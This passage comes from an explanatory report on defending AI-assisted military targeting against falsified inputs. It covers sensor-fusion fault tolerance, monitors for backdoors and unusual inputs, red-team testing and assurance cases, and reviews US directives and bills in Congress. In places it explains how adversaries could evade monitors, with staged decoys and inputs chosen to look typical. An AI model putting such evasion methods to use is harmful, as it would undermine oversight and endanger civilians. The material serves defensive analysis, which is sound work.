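Analysts can find falsified entries by comparing the database with an archived copy stored where an intruder cannot edit it. The copy still contains all the old mistakes, so this comparison can supplement a fresh review but not replace it.

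Krohley argues that human observation on the ground will become the only reliable way to find out what is true despite synthetic content online. He would also use AI agents to filter out fakes, but doubts that filtering is enough. He criticizes US forces for having used soldiers as sensors to gather data points without asking them to interpret what they saw. He wants people in the field to write structured analysis that feeds into the AI systems.

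A person at the gate can notice patients going in, which an overhead image may not show. But "only reliable" is too strong, because informants can lie, take bribes or repeat what a neighbour read online, and few American soldiers or academics could have walked past a building in Minab before the war. Krohley also writes mainly about understanding populations, not about checking individual target records. His argument supports using human observation as an extra source more than as the final authority.

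### Fusion rules that tolerate false readings

Covariance intersection protects against counting the same evidence twice, but not against a sensor that reports a false position with a small claimed error. Other fusion rules are designed for that case.

Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) has each sensor report an interval instead of a single value. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The software doesn't need to know which sensors are faulty. It finds every point that at least n − f intervals cover and returns the shortest interval containing all those points.

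Suppose four sensors report how many metres along a road a lorry is, and staff assume that at most one of them is faulty:

| Sensor | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| A | 480 to 520 |
| B | 490 to 530 |
| C | 500 to 540 |
| D (false) | 620 to 660 |

The result is 500 to 520, the range that three intervals cover. Averaging the midpoints would give 542.5, which is outside all three correct intervals. A subtler adversary could make D report 515 to 555, which would widen the result to 500 to 530, but that range would still contain the lorry's position.

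Marzullo proved how wide the result can become. If f is less than n/3, the result is never wider than the widest interval from a correct sensor. If f is at least n/3 but less than n/2, it is never wider than the widest interval from any sensor, including faulty ones. If f is n/2 or more, the width has no limit.

Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi derived a related limit for objects that move, in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). In their basic model, the object moves according to known linear rules, the readings contain no ordinary noise, and an attacker controls a fixed set of q sensors and can make them report anything. Software can recover the object's state (its position and speed, for example) from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every x other than zero,

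|supp(Cx) ∪ supp(CAx) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹x)| > 2q

Here x is the difference between two possible states, A describes how the state changes from one round to the next, C describes what the sensors measure, and supp is the set of sensors whose reading is not zero. In words, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If they differed on only 2q, an attacker could falsify half of those sensors and make the readings fit both states equally well. With p sensors, q therefore cannot exceed ⌈p/2⌉ − 1, which is always less than half of p. A system with five sensors, for example, can tolerate at most two corrupted ones.

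The condition also shows why the total number of sensors can mislead. If only three of five sensors respond to sideways movement, 3 must exceed 2q, so the system tolerates one corrupted sensor but not two. The same logic suggests caution about buildings, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose a folder on a former barracks contains five sources, but only an informant and a telephone directory would differ if the building were now a clinic. If one of those two is false, the question stays undecided, because the other three sources would be the same in either case.

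Sensors that share a weakness cause a worse problem. Suppose sensors B, C and D are on drones that find their position from the same satellite navigation signal, and an enemy transmitter shifts all three so that they report 620 to 660, 630 to 670 and 640 to 680. The rule that allows for one faulty sensor returns 640 to 660, which is narrow but wrong. Marzullo's guarantee does not cover this case, because three sensors were faulty and staff had assumed at most one. To choose f, staff need to count the ways an enemy could corrupt the readings. The four sensors here form only two independent groups, so if one group is false, the other can't outvote it.

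### Watching for unusual inputs

Software can also flag inputs that differ from a model's training data. Models do this unreliably on their own, and the National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. To counter backdoors, they propose a separate monitor that checks for falling performance while the system runs. Testers can check the monitor by planting a backdoor, triggering it, and seeing whether the monitor reacts.

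The National Academies recommend such monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance. In the illustrative example, shielding 5 records barely changes overall performance, so such a monitor would probably miss it.

A monitor that examines individual inputs could do better. Suppose it flags 80% of the shielded records and 5% of all others. Staff then investigate about 54 records instead of 1,000, although only 4 of the 54 are shielded. If they resolve every flagged case correctly, wrong approvals fall from 4.5 to about 1.3. But the adversary can also choose inputs that don't look unusual. Dummy army lorries parked outside a clinic make it look like a typical barracks, a type of scene the model has processed many times. If the monitor flags such scenes no more often than ordinary ones, wrong approvals fall only to 4.3.

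### Red-team testing

A red team searches for inputs that an ordinary test would not include. It adds the attacks it finds to the threat model and measures how well they work, but this does not lower any error rate until someone repairs the weaknesses they exploit. The National Academies want the Air Force's red teams to work closely with its testers, who can then check defences against the attacks the teams have found.

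Staff should report the success rate of the best attack as well as the average. In the earlier example of ten decoy designs, a red team that reported only the 10% average would hide the one design that succeeds 55% of the time.

If a red team makes 30 independent attempts with one kind of deception and all of them fail, that deception's true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The result provides no estimate for deceptions the team didn't try.

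The scope of a test also matters, because separate reviews can each pass a vulnerable system, as Kapusta and colleagues describe. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and don't try altered images. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that a false sensor feed could make it move dangerously. In targeting, one team might confirm that nobody can edit the database and another that the classifier is accurate. Neither would have parked dummy vehicles outside an empty building to see if the building reaches the strike list. A useful exercise would run from the scene to the commander's approval, at the pace of a real campaign. DARPA's SABER exercises, which have no public results yet, cover only part of that path.

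### Assurance cases

With several controls in place, a commander needs to know what the claim that the system is safe depends on. Kapusta and colleagues propose writing this down as an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a stated claim is true. Here is a short one for the illustrative example with the fourth check added:

```
Claim: if an enemy shields up to 5 records, there will be
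fewer than 1 wrong approval expected per 1,000 nominations
├── The first three checks let through no more than 4.5
│     Evidence: planted errors, some of them shielded
├── The fourth check shares no input with the others
│     Evidence: signed provenance of every source
├── The enemy cannot reach the fourth check's source
│     Evidence: red-team attempts
└── The fourth check misses at most one wrong record in ten
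      Evidence: test sites whose use staff have confirmed
```

If the evidence for the third line fails, the expected number could rise from 0.45 to about 4, and the claim would no longer be supported. The commander could not see this from a single confidence score. Kapusta and colleagues also want staff to repeat the validation periodically or after particular events, which here might include losing a drone or discovering a new kind of decoy.

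People who write assurance cases usually want their system approved, so they have a reason to choose claims they can support. The main claim in Kapusta and colleagues' framework applies only while the system operates "within its defined scope". If that scope excludes decoys, the system can fail against them without contradicting the claim. The solution is to include hostile conditions in the scope and have someone outside the programme try to refute each line of the case.

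Browne and Bailey suggest minimum standards in five areas: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. A system would have to meet all five, so high accuracy could not make up for untrained users. They propose these standards because the Pentagon's usual nine-level scale of technological maturity was designed mainly for hardware. An AI system could reach level 7, which requires a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey accept that building statistical confidence may take thousands of test cases and slow deployment, but they consider the delay worthwhile given the possible consequences of failure in combat.

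### The military case against delay

Checks also reject valid targets. If the fourth check in the illustrative example rejects 10% of the 950 correct records, it removes 95 valid targets. Some might be launchers that go on to hit troops or cities. Losing these targets could also prolong the war, and a longer war may kill more civilians than the check saves.

The Trump administration argues forcefully for speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that AI can protect troops, make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Hegseth memo of 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of acting. It covers approvals for counter-drone equipment,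 not strikes, but the principle is sound for both. Rejecting a target also has consequences, and a staff that counts only wrong approvals will ignore them.

Under the memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This rule would be dangerous in targeting, because if reviewers had to justify rejections but not approvals, approving a doubtful record would be easier than rejecting it.

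The fourth check spares some valid targets for each wrong approval it prevents, and the number depends on whether anyone is attacking the inputs. Under the attack in the example, the check prevents about 4 wrong approvals and spares about 24 valid targets for each. Without an attack, it prevents only about 0.5 wrong approvals, and the ratio rises to nearly 200 valid targets per wrong approval prevented. A commander who considers a strike on a civilian object 50 times as bad as sparing a valid target would want the check only under the attack.

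But those figures assume that every rejection is final. Suppose a rejected record instead gets another look, through a source independent of all four checks and with the same error rates:

| Procedure | Wrong approvals under attack | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks | 4.5 | 0 |
| Fourth check, with final rejections | 0.45 | 95 |
| Fourth check, with another look at each rejection | 0.85 | 9.5 |

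The extra look recovers about 85 valid targets and adds 0.4 wrong approvals. Staff would have to re-examine only about 100 sites. At the earlier guess of half an hour per site, that would take around 50 hours, or about five hours for a team of ten.

Delay does less harm with buildings than with launchers, so an army could require the fourth check for fixed sites and accept more risk with launchers. The hardest cases are fixed sites where surprise matters, such as a headquarters that will empty as soon as the first bomb falls. Waiting a day could mean missing the people inside, but the side that starts the war can check its list of headquarters beforehand.

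### What US rules require

The 2012 version of the main US policy, Directive 3000.09, already listed enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises the 2023 version as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must also evaluate whether the weapons that office oversees have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

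The directive in effect requires tests against an enemy, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Like the directive's senior reviews, this requirement may not cover software such as Maven. If it doesn't, the armed forces could comply fully with the directive without testing whether a staged scene can get a clinic onto a strike list.

President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. These definitions determine which systems are subject to the tests.

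The memorandum goes further than the directive. It calls for testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt, which would include targeting software. It also calls for robustness, defined as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside intended operating conditions. Standard testing methods were due within 120 days, by 3 October, but they go to White House officials for review first and may stay classified. The memorandum sets no acceptable miss rate and, as Small Wars Journal points out, doesn't specify who would carry out the "rigorous oversight" it promises.

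The most relevant guidance on data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cyber agency CISA and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in May 2025. Its non-binding recommendations include tracking provenance, using checksums to detect altered files, and signing revisions digitally. It also covers poisoned data and drift, the gradual change of incoming data away from what a model was trained on. If an agency followed all the recommendations, its data would be much harder to tamper with, but its records could still be out of date, for example by listing a building as a barracks after it had become a school.

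### The proposals in Congress

Directives can also change without a vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point to Congress in June, and objected that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is undefined. The group wanted the law to guarantee that whoever approves a target has enough time and information to exercise real judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went some way towards this in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text as largely following a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of Mark Kelly's proposal added. It would write the directive's review process into law and require ways for operators to supervise and stop a system. Three provisions bear directly on corrupted inputs:

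- Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which is a form of provenance.
- The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries".
- The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository might be the most useful provision for estimating error rates. A near miss shows which checks passed a wrong record before another caught it, and engineers need that evidence to estimate how often checks miss the same error. The testing requirement could be hard to meet, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. None of the provisions Liang describes would set an expiry date for target records or require a fresh look before a strike. The final definitions would determine how far the provisions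 apply to software that only recommends targets.

Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The House committee's version of the defence bill would direct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to it.

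The House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill by early December. Democrats had won control of both chambers in the November elections. Afterwards, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the bill for a new autonomous warfare command was still in doubt. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and supporters of the AI provisions will have to reintroduce them.
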